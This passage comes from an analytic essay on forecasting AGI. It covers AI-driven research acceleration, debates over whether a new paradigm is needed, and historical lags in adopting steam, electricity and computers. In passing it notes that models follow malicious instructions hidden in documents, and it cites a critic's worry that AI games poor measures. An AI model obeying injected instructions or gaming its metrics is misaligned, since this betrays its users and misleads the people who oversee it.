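Finally, fast progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so after several months at the higher speed, researchers need more help just to maintain it. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now gives an uplift of about 10x. That is close to the 12x from the staff polls, but the polls are too imprecise to confirm it. Like Redwood Research's serial labor acceleration, a 10x uplift would mean that every researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth far more than a staff ten times as large.

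The result depends heavily on how much compute limits research. If α is 0.2, well within Kwa's range, doubling research output takes 32 times the labor, and tripling it takes 243 times. Almost nobody thinks Anthropic's researchers are that much faster. So if compute matters as much as Kwa assumes, either the acceleration from AI is smaller than METR thinks, or AI has also made each experiment more productive. The second possibility matters because improving research taste could make the loop self-sustaining.

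Cotra's estimate would also count against Kwa's forecast. If uplift rose from about 1.6x in January to 10x in October, then uplift minus 1 doubled roughly every two and a half months, at least twice as fast as Kwa assumed.

According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

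METR's finding covers one year of fast progress at one company, which is consistent with the acceleration either compounding or fading. In the growth equation, a fixed uplift speeds up progress only for a while. If AI's help stopped increasing at 10x, ideas would keep getting harder to find, and the growth rate would gradually fall back toward its old level. Sustained acceleration needs uplift to keep rising faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

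### The revision of November 10

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR published. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the assessment implies a 1.7x acceleration caused by AI. Applying METR's 80% to the benchmark estimate gives roughly the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That acceleration would put the real world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

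Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times faster by November. They looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. In the meantime, they used several simpler models to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
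|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The mix of automated tasks at Anthropic keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
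| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity occurs | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI-driven acceleration was 1.7x in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The filtered forecast keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Also requiring that AI-driven acceleration was 1.2x in May 2026 makes the forecast later. Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if only some of its settings were wrong, but it is much less reliable if the model's structure may be wrong too. An outcome the model gave less than a 4% chance is a reason to suspect a structural problem. The group's 2027 forecast therefore shouldn't rest much on the February median.

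The simpler models give fairly similar results, but they share much of their evidence. Most use data from Anthropic or its staff, and Davidson's assumes the runaway loop that the other evidence is supposed to establish. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd also got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but Todd extended Anthropic's figures on automation levels, so his result isn't independent either. Two of the methods leave out any further speedup from automation and still reach 2027, which is the best argument that the new dates don't depend entirely on a runaway loop.

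The size of the revision also depends on which of METR's estimates a forecaster trusts. If the lower figure of 1.4 is more accurate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI-driven acceleration is only about 1.3x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so that result would not be very surprising and would probably justify a much smaller change in dates.

AI's coding ability could also stay ahead of its research judgment. In the median run of the filtered model, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026, but the evidence on this is mixed. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, however, newer models fell short on research tasks.

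If AI's judgment keeps improving mainly where a computer can check the answer, companies will have automated coders, but people's decisions about what to build and the supply of chips to test it will still limit their progress. The long gap between an automated coder and near-full automation in Kwa's model would then be a better guide than the February 2027 median. If AI starts choosing better experiments than Anthropic's researchers do, the 2027 dates will look much more likely, even if the rest of the industry is a year behind, because only one company has to develop a superhuman AI researcher.

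## Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Forecasts based on capability trends, inputs or the research feedback loop mostly assume that developers will keep building AI with roughly today's methods. Many researchers think these methods will never produce AGI, because today's systems lack an ability that only a different method could supply. If they are right, benchmark scores could keep rising for years without AGI arriving, and its date would depend on when someone invents that method.

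### What counts as a paradigm shift

A *paradigm* is a general method of building AI. In the current one, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, developers pretrain a large transformer, a type of neural network, to predict human-made data such as text. They then adjust it in several further stages, increasingly with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to use as much training compute as pretraining, or more. When people use the finished model, it can reason at length, look things up and run software, but its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed.

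A *paradigm shift* replaces a core part of such a method: the architecture, the training objective, or the way the system updates what it has learned. Ordinary algorithmic progress keeps the core and makes it more efficient or adds to it. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish "evolutions" of the paradigm, which many researchers are already working on, from shifts such as completely new architectures or optimization procedures.

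Some important cases are hard to classify:

| Change | What stays the same | What is new | Paradigm shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Neural networks that learn by gradually reducing their errors | The architecture | Yes |
| Reasoning models (2024) | The pretrained transformer | Large-scale reinforcement learning, and long thinking before an answer | Disputed |
| Agents with tools | The model | Software that lets it act | No |
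| Learning on the job | Depends on the method | Either better notes and memory, or parameters that keep changing | Only if the parameters keep changing |
| World models | Depends on the method | Either an ability that emerges in today's models, or a new training objective | Only with a new objective or architecture |

Whether learning on the job, or *continual learning*, requires a new paradigm depends on how the model does it. A model can write notes and reread them the next day within the current paradigm, but changing its parameters with each day's work would end the separation between training and use.

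A *world model* is an internal model of how a situation changes, which lets a system predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among possible paradigm shifts, but the reliable emergence of internal ones among evolutions. Two people could therefore agree that AGI needs better world models and still disagree about whether it needs a new paradigm.

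### Rare or routine

The blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind today's chatbots in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The recent ones are modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), training chatbots on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). There has been a paradigm shift about every four years since 2010 if all four count, but only two in 16 years, and none in the last nine, if only the first two do.

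Reasoning models are the most important disputed case of a paradigm shift. People who count them as one can point out that METR's time horizon kept rising through the shift in 2024. On this view, needing another shift is no reason to expect a delay, because the trend already includes such shifts. Others will say that large language models have all come from a single paradigm, so their record can't show what happens when that paradigm stops yielding progress.

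There is some evidence for each view. ryan_greenblatt observed in August 2025 that progress had involved no very large jumps, despite a big increase in reinforcement learning. This fits the view that reasoning models added to the existing paradigm better than the view that they replaced it. But progress can look smooth even when methods change abruptly, as Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, argued in a September debate with other researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He drew a comparison with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which looked like a straight line for decades but depended on many separate inventions. Similarly, returns from pretraining were diminishing when reinforcement learning arrived and kept progress going. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese transcript of the debate,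 gives the comparison in full.

The forum post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, takes a middle position. It expects AGI to need several more major breakthroughs, and counts reasoning models as the only one in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even in its fast scenario, AGI is hard to imagine before the end of 2028 without unusual luck. In its slow scenario, breakthroughs come only every few years and AI has not transformed the world by 2035. The rate of breakthroughs accounts for much of the difference between the two scenarios.

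### The argument for later dates

The argument that a missing paradigm puts AGI far in the future has four premises:

1. Current AI systems lack some ability.
2. More scale and incremental improvements will not supply it.
3. AGI requires it.
4. The idea that would supply it will take a long time to find and develop.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). People often defend the first premise at length and then treat the conclusion as established.

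The best-known proponents of a new paradigm name different missing abilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to start a company that works on world models, thinks AI systems still need to understand how the world works and use that understanding to plan. In his view, predicting text does not teach a system what its actions will do. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not large language models.

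The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes reliable reasoning and has long argued for combining neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In his essay *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, written before the reasoning models, he answered "Probably so."

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. By this definition, a system that has practiced a million similar problems may be very skilled, but that skill is little evidence of intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a related concern on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

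Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn continually from its own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His new company, Oak Lab, starts from the "big world hypothesis," the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only learn an approximation and must keep updating it. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed therefore call synthetic training data "a big mistake."

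These proposals depart from current practice to different degrees. Marcus would add a different kind of component to neural networks, while LeCun and Sutton would keep neural networks and change how they learn. Because the critics propose different changes, their agreement that something is missing is weaker evidence that any particular ability is missing than it first appears.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

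People often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that AGI is far away. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The wording supports only part of the second premise. The question covers scaling up, but not whether scale plus incremental improvements would be enough. It also contains no date, so a researcher who expected one more important idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could have answered "very unlikely". Doubts about current methods are compatible with expecting AGI soon. Genewein and colleagues, for example, report a fairly broad consensus that the present method is insufficient for human-level AGI, but they also think AGI may come within a decade, perhaps much sooner, and that today's paradigm might evolve into it fairly smoothly.

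The survey answers also predate most of the evidence from reasoning models. A large majority of the researchers surveyed rejected the simplest route to AGI, which few AI companies now follow.

### Reasoning, learning and physical skill

AI's recent results in mathematics are the biggest change in the evidence about what current systems lack. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they struggled with school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In fall 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours by proving that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann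 hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A long proof fails if a single step is wrong, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that current systems can't reason reliably. A defender of Marcus could answer that Lean is the kind of symbolic system he wanted to combine with neural networks. This is a fair point about which design works, but it gives little reason to expect AGI later, because companies have already built the combination. It is still unclear how reliably the models reason about subjects where no checker exists.

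Mathematics also shows what models still lack. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields". Genewein and colleagues call a similar concern the *abstraction barrier*. AI learns mainly from concepts people have already formed, so it may be unable to form important new ones from raw data. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. His reply shows that people overestimated how much research depends on the ability, but not that AI has it.

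Chollet's tests have a similar history. Each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test shows a few examples of a change to a colored grid, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with far more compute. Chollet's organization released a harder version in March 2025. Reasoning models at first scored in single digits on it, but the best models passed 50% before the end of the year. Reasoning models adapt to new puzzles far better than their predecessors. However, companies can train on similar puzzles, and a high score that requires a lot of compute is weak evidence of efficient learning. The third version therefore uses interactive games without instructions and compares how many actions people and AI need.

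In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), from late November, Patel still describes how quickly people master a video game they have never seen as one of the key ways they differ from current AI models.

Learning over long periods remains difficult too. O'Neill says in 张's transcript that after hundreds of small updates, standard fine-tuning methods cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses general abilities it acquired earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes this as a conflict between plasticity and stability. A model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, and developers have to start again with a new one.

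Robots are further behind. In late November 2026, the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil said he expected AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He named this as progress for the coming year, which suggests there is still a lot of physical work AI can't do.

The first premise is therefore still true, but for fewer abilities than in 2024. It has become much weaker for reasoning and somewhat weaker for solving new kinds of puzzles, but remains strong for learning on the job and for physical skill.

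### Whether today's methods can fill the gaps

Researchers have often been wrong about which abilities need a new idea. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, recalls that simple text prediction worked despite a plausible early argument that developers would need a better objective. The argument was that the important part of understanding a text makes up so little of the prediction error that noise would drown it out. Schulman adds that the most important advances have often been kinds of generalization that nobody had reason to expect.

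This record supports optimism about scale, but it includes only gaps that have already closed. Genewein and colleagues name several remaining gaps that might require major changes, mainly because models learn from a large fixed collection of data. Models still make up facts, follow malicious instructions hidden in documents, and estimate their own uncertainty poorly. A model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may also treat its own choices as evidence about the world. All these problems have eased somewhat with each generation of models, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that will continue.

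Developers can approach continual learning incrementally. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, evaluates updates to its Composer model about every five hours and deploys those that improve its scores on internal tests. The participants in the September debate expect model releases to speed up from every three months to every week, day and eventually hour. By then, users might not care whether the model learns continually or a company keeps replacing it. Larger memories and better notes could also help. The main obstacle to this approach is the forgetting that O'Neill describes, which gets worse as small updates accumulate.

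The incremental route still requires someone to set up and grade the training. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. A human-like learner wouldn't need such lessons for every skill, so Patel was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about this kind of training. His argument is persuasive for AGI that must learn thousands of occupations, but companies might instead build environments for the few skills that AI research needs and let AI develop the rest.

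Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, doubts that this would be enough. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature."

### Which milestones need the missing ability

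The third premise depends on how a forecaster defines arrival. High-level machine intelligence requires robots that can do far more than fold laundry, but an automated coder needs neither robots nor a deep understanding of physical objects. A forecaster can therefore accept LeCun's view of what AI lacks and still expect automated coders soon.

The debaters disagree about how hard it is to automate AI research. Schulman thinks it is relatively easy because so much of the work is code and mathematics. O'Neill considers it essentially equivalent to building superintelligence, because it requires continual learning and the ability to combine very large amounts of context. Schulman therefore expects AI to surpass top human experts at all cognitive work on a computer sooner, in three to four years, while O'Neill expects this in five to ten. O'Neill is also the debater most worried about a missing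 paradigm, so a person can accept that worry without predicting a date late in the century.

Even if AI can automate AI research, the missing abilities might delay AI that matches top experts in virtually every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't cover the step from a superhuman AI researcher to that broader ability. Collecting data from the other fields might be the slow part. If someone expected AI to hit a ceiling before becoming general, faster research at Anthropic would be no reason to change their mind. This seems right, so the AI Futures Project's two 2027 forecasts, one for AI research and one for all cognitive work, need separate support. The first depends much less than the second on whether AGI needs a new paradigm.

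### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel has held both views, and his essays show which premises changed. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that large companies were slow to use AI because language models lacked fundamental abilities, above all continual learning, and so it was hard to get normal human work out of them. He did not blame stodgy managers. Earlier in 2026 he would probably still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 13, 2026, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

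Patel changed his view of what AI needs in order to automate AI research, but he did not conclude that the models had learned to learn. In his replies to critics, he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor."

Patel's main reason was mathematics, where AI went from solving school problems to solving famous open ones in about two years by combining great persistence with knowledge of many fields. He thinks these strengths are even more useful in AI research, because AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. Progress on many AI research problems can also be measured, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. As a sign that the change has begun, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than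 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel now thinks AI that is narrowly good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress would include the learning abilities that current models lack. He still accepts the first of the four premises, but he denies that automated AI research needs the missing ability and expects the automated researchers to find it quickly.

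One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of making AGI, because AI is likely to game a poor measure. Patel answered that researchers can use several demanding measures that don't assume any paradigm, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

He also replied to the worry about data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, spending between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This weakens Tadepalli's objection for knowledge that people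 have already written down, but much less for skills that leave few written records, such as managing a team or repairing a machine.

Patel's change of view is well reasoned, but it assumes that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI has done best. His measures are also easier to trust with hindsight. In the September debate, he observed that nobody in 2014 would have thought to optimize text prediction.

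### Whether AI can find the next paradigm

If AI research becomes mostly automated, AI itself could look for the missing idea. The transformer's history gives some reason to think it would succeed. According to Patel, many researchers had already identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a way to train faster and carry information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the next architecture is also a combination of known ideas, current AI is well suited to finding it.

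O'Neill counters that current models learn to pursue goals that someone else has specified, while a paradigm shift may require a goal that nobody can specify beforehand. His example is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train models to predict large amounts of text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. O'Neill sees this as a leap of intuition because no existing measure of progress pointed to it. He doubts that any number of language models could find the best possible method if today's is too far from it. Progress would then level off.

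Millidge thinks the loop requires AI to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a better goal, and to keep doing this for a long time without going off course. In Epoch AI's tests, recent models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts, which suggests they can't yet do this well. But Millidge thinks a lasting plateau is unlikely, partly because reinforcement learning has already produced some of the generalization that skeptics doubted.

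The history of AI includes both kinds of discovery, so we can't tell from it which kind comes next. O'Neill's argument also assumes that AI would have to make the leap alone. People will still be looking too, and Lambert expects coding agents to make good ideas more valuable by making them easier to test. A researcher could try an unusual idea in days instead of months, even if no AI would have proposed it. AI that can't invent its successor could still shorten the wait considerably. It would help least if researchers lack promising ideas rather than time to test them.

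A new idea could also make AGI arrive sooner. A forecaster who expects current methods to reach AGI in 2035 should allow for the chance that a better method gets there in 2030. Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes how continual learning might have a large effect. Copies of one model could do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. It might become superintelligent without any further improvement in algorithms. Patel expected this jump to be spread out, because companies have an incentive to release partial versions before they have a complete solution.

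If current methods would eventually be enough to reach AGI, a paradigm shift can only make it arrive earlier. Otherwise, AGI cannot arrive until a shift happens.

### How long a new idea takes

Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait with *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb for how long something will last when its age is the only evidence. If a paradigm has lasted *T* years without a comparable discovery, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

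*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

The median wait is therefore *T*. There is a 25% chance that the next discovery comes within *T* ÷ 3 years, and a 75% chance that it comes within 3*T*. Alexander gives the median and the early date, and the formula also implies a late one:

| Last comparable discovery | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
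| Transformer, 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander uses the early dates to argue that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the next few years. That is correct, but by the same calculation, a person who thinks AGI needs something as new as the transformer should also give a 25% chance that nobody finds it before the 2050s. The dates also depend heavily on how large the missing idea is, and that question remains open after reasoning models. Alexander thinks the rule overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them.

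After an idea is discovered, it takes time to develop and use at scale. In Alexander's list, multilayer neural networks date from 1967, 43 years before modern deep learning. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. In January 2022, Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. OpenAI released its first reasoning model less than three years later.

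Delays have become much shorter, and a likely reason is that more computing power was already available each time a new idea appeared. Developers spent most of the transformer's five years scaling it up. Alexander argues that this work is already done, so a company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

This works only if the new paradigm runs well on existing chips. Genewein and colleagues include brain-like and analog hardware among the possible shifts, and either would need new chips and perhaps new factories. The examples also leave out ideas that never succeeded. The Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 attempt to give neural networks a separate memory and overcome some of their theoretical limits, has not replaced standard architectures after twelve years. Nobody could have known in 2014 that it would do worse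 than attention, and Sutton's program faces the same uncertainty now. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he already has, so in his view the fourth premise may be false for continual learning. But no one has shown such a cure working in a model as large as today's best.

Two or three years seems a reasonable guess for how long an idea that suits existing hardware would take to go from publication to large-scale use. Adding two years to the transformer row gives 2031, 2037 and 2055. Almost the whole range of published dates is therefore compatible with AGI needing one more idea of that size.

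### Forecasting beyond a shift

Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects. Incremental improvements have visible research communities, early results and trends that a forecaster can follow. A paradigm shift probably begins when researchers hit the limits of the old method, and until then nobody knows which new method will succeed or how its abilities will grow with compute. The new method might need far less data or energy, in which case the resource limits on today's models would be of little use for forecasting.

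Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues instead that extrapolating from language models is still the best way to forecast AGI, even if they never become AGI themselves. He expects companies to try new ideas as soon as scaling stops working, spend a few months in confusion, and then resume progress from the same point and at the same speed.

O'Neill's comparison with Moore's law supports this view for shifts that add to the existing method. But METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four around the time reasoning models, the most recent candidate for such a shift, appeared. If even a shift as modest as reasoning models nearly doubled the growth rate, a forecaster has little basis for assuming that a larger one would leave it unchanged. The old trend is a reasonable middle estimate for the years after a shift, but the range on both sides should be much wider than for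 the years before it.

Forecasters who disagree about whether AGI needs a new paradigm can still make similar short-term forecasts. In their November debate, as Patel reports, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Both agreed that this was not a huge difference. However, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a harder milestone, so part of the gap comes from the different definitions. The rest depends largely on what each expects to happen if AI does not surpass human experts in the next two years, and current trends are least informative about that case.

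## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread

Forecasters who have decided whether today's methods are enough can estimate when AI will have particular capabilities. To estimate when it will affect the economy, they also need an assumption about *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from first use to deep and general use. People who expect diffusion to take decades usually reason from the history of steam, electricity and computers.

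Economists call these *general-purpose technologies*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, give such a technology three marks:

- Many industries use it.
- It keeps improving for a long time.
- It makes research more productive in the industries that use it, so they invent further things around it.

The last of these helps explain why the benefits are large and why they take time to arrive, since much of the value depends on inventions that other people have yet to make. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that suppliers and users will both innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions. Each side also has trouble predicting what the other will develop.

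### From a central shaft to a motor on each machine

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example in a 1990 article comparing the computer with the dynamo, an early electric generator.

In a typical American factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. The engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts and belts kept moving all day even if few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop production throughout the building.

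Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories changed to *group drive*, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the direct saving was small.

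The large gains came from *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could now arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere in the building, and the roof no longer had to support heavy machinery. In 1901 a professor of electrical engineering told colleagues that factories often got 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Most factories still took another two decades to adopt unit drive.

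Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the figures behind this table, which covers US manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machines | Growth in output per hour of work over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

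For thirty years, electrification advanced while productivity growth slowed. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) find that manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

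David and Wright blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked, because replacing them early would have lost money. Machine-tool makers also had to adapt, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had redesigned only 30% of their products to take individual motors. Power was also expensive. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, almost 7% a year in the following decade, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators.

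Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganize work. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's 1990 article, the spread of motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. Part of the surge came from labor market changes that had little to do with electrification, so the forty years between the first power stations and the surge don't measure only how long electrification takes.

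### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's 1769 engine.

The delay with steam had a different cause. American factories that changed from water to steam power kept their shafts and belts, so they needed no fundamental redesign. But steam engines had to get much better, and Crafts finds that the technology realized its potential only with high-pressure steam after 1850. A forecaster who thinks AI will improve very quickly has good reason to expect this kind of delay to be much shorter, but weaker reason to expect organizations to change quickly.

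Computers followed electricity's pattern more closely. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." From 1988 to 1996, US business output relative to labor and capital grew only 0.11% a year. Growth in output per hour recovered to around 2% a year in the late 1990s.

Part of the explanation is that computers were less common than they seemed. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers were about as widespread in the American economy of the late 1980s as electric power was in American factories at the start of the 20th century.

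The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that many firms had gained little or nothing from computers while others had gained a great deal. The firms that benefited had reorganized, often by decentralizing decisions or simplifying their supply chains.

The disappointment of the 1980s may also reflect unrealistic expectations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares all three technologies and concludes that information technology's contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

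| Technology | Starting point | Large effect on productivity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's engine, 1769 | Around 1870 | About 100 years |
| Electricity, US factories | First power stations, 1881–82 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers, US | Microprocessor, about 1970 | Late 1990s | 25–30 years |

The lags seem to get shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and each lag depends on the chosen starting point. The lag for computers is about 50 years if counted from the first computer programs, which is longer than electricity's. For AI, a lag of 25–40 years would end in 2035–2050 if counted from modern deep learning in 2010, and in 2047–2062 if counted from ChatGPT in 2022.

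### The S-shaped adoption curve

The share of people or firms using a technology tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest formula for this pattern is the logistic curve:

share in use = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the year in which half of the possible users have adopted the technology, and *k* is the growth constant. While the share is small, it grows almost exponentially at a rate of *k* per year. Later it slows because fewer people are left to adopt. The formula can also be written as

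ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) = *k* × (*t* − *t*₀).

The left side is about −2.2 when the share is 10% and +2.2 when it is 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 ÷ *k* years. That is ten years if the growth constant *k* is 0.44 a year, and forty years if it is 0.11.

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology grows each year by roughly *k* × share × (1 − share), where *k* is a constant. This growth is fastest when half of them have adopted, so the biggest economic effects should come well after the technology first becomes popular. David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the halfway mark. Electric motors passed it in about 1918, just before productivity growth surged.

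Between 1899 and 1929, the growth constant for electric motors' share of factory power averaged about 0.14, which implies 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. But the constant fell from 0.29 in the 1890s to 0.19 in the next decade and about 0.12 in each of the two decades after that. Someone extending the 1890s trend would have expected motors to supply half of factory power by 1909 and 90% by 1917. They supplied 25% in 1909 and had reached only 86% by 1939.

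Early adopters tend to be the users who gain most or have least to rebuild. In 1889 printers and publishers, who valued clean and steady power, owned over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing, but the speed at which they adopted motors was a poor guide to how fast other manufacturers would. The adoption curve also includes motors that turned old shafts as well as those built into new machines, so it rose well before factories had made the changes that mattered most.

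Countries that adopt a technology later can catch up quickly because they can avoid the mistakes others made. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Productivity growth in British factories had roughly tripled from its rate before the First World War, but only to 1.9% a year, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think management and schooling explain part of the difference.

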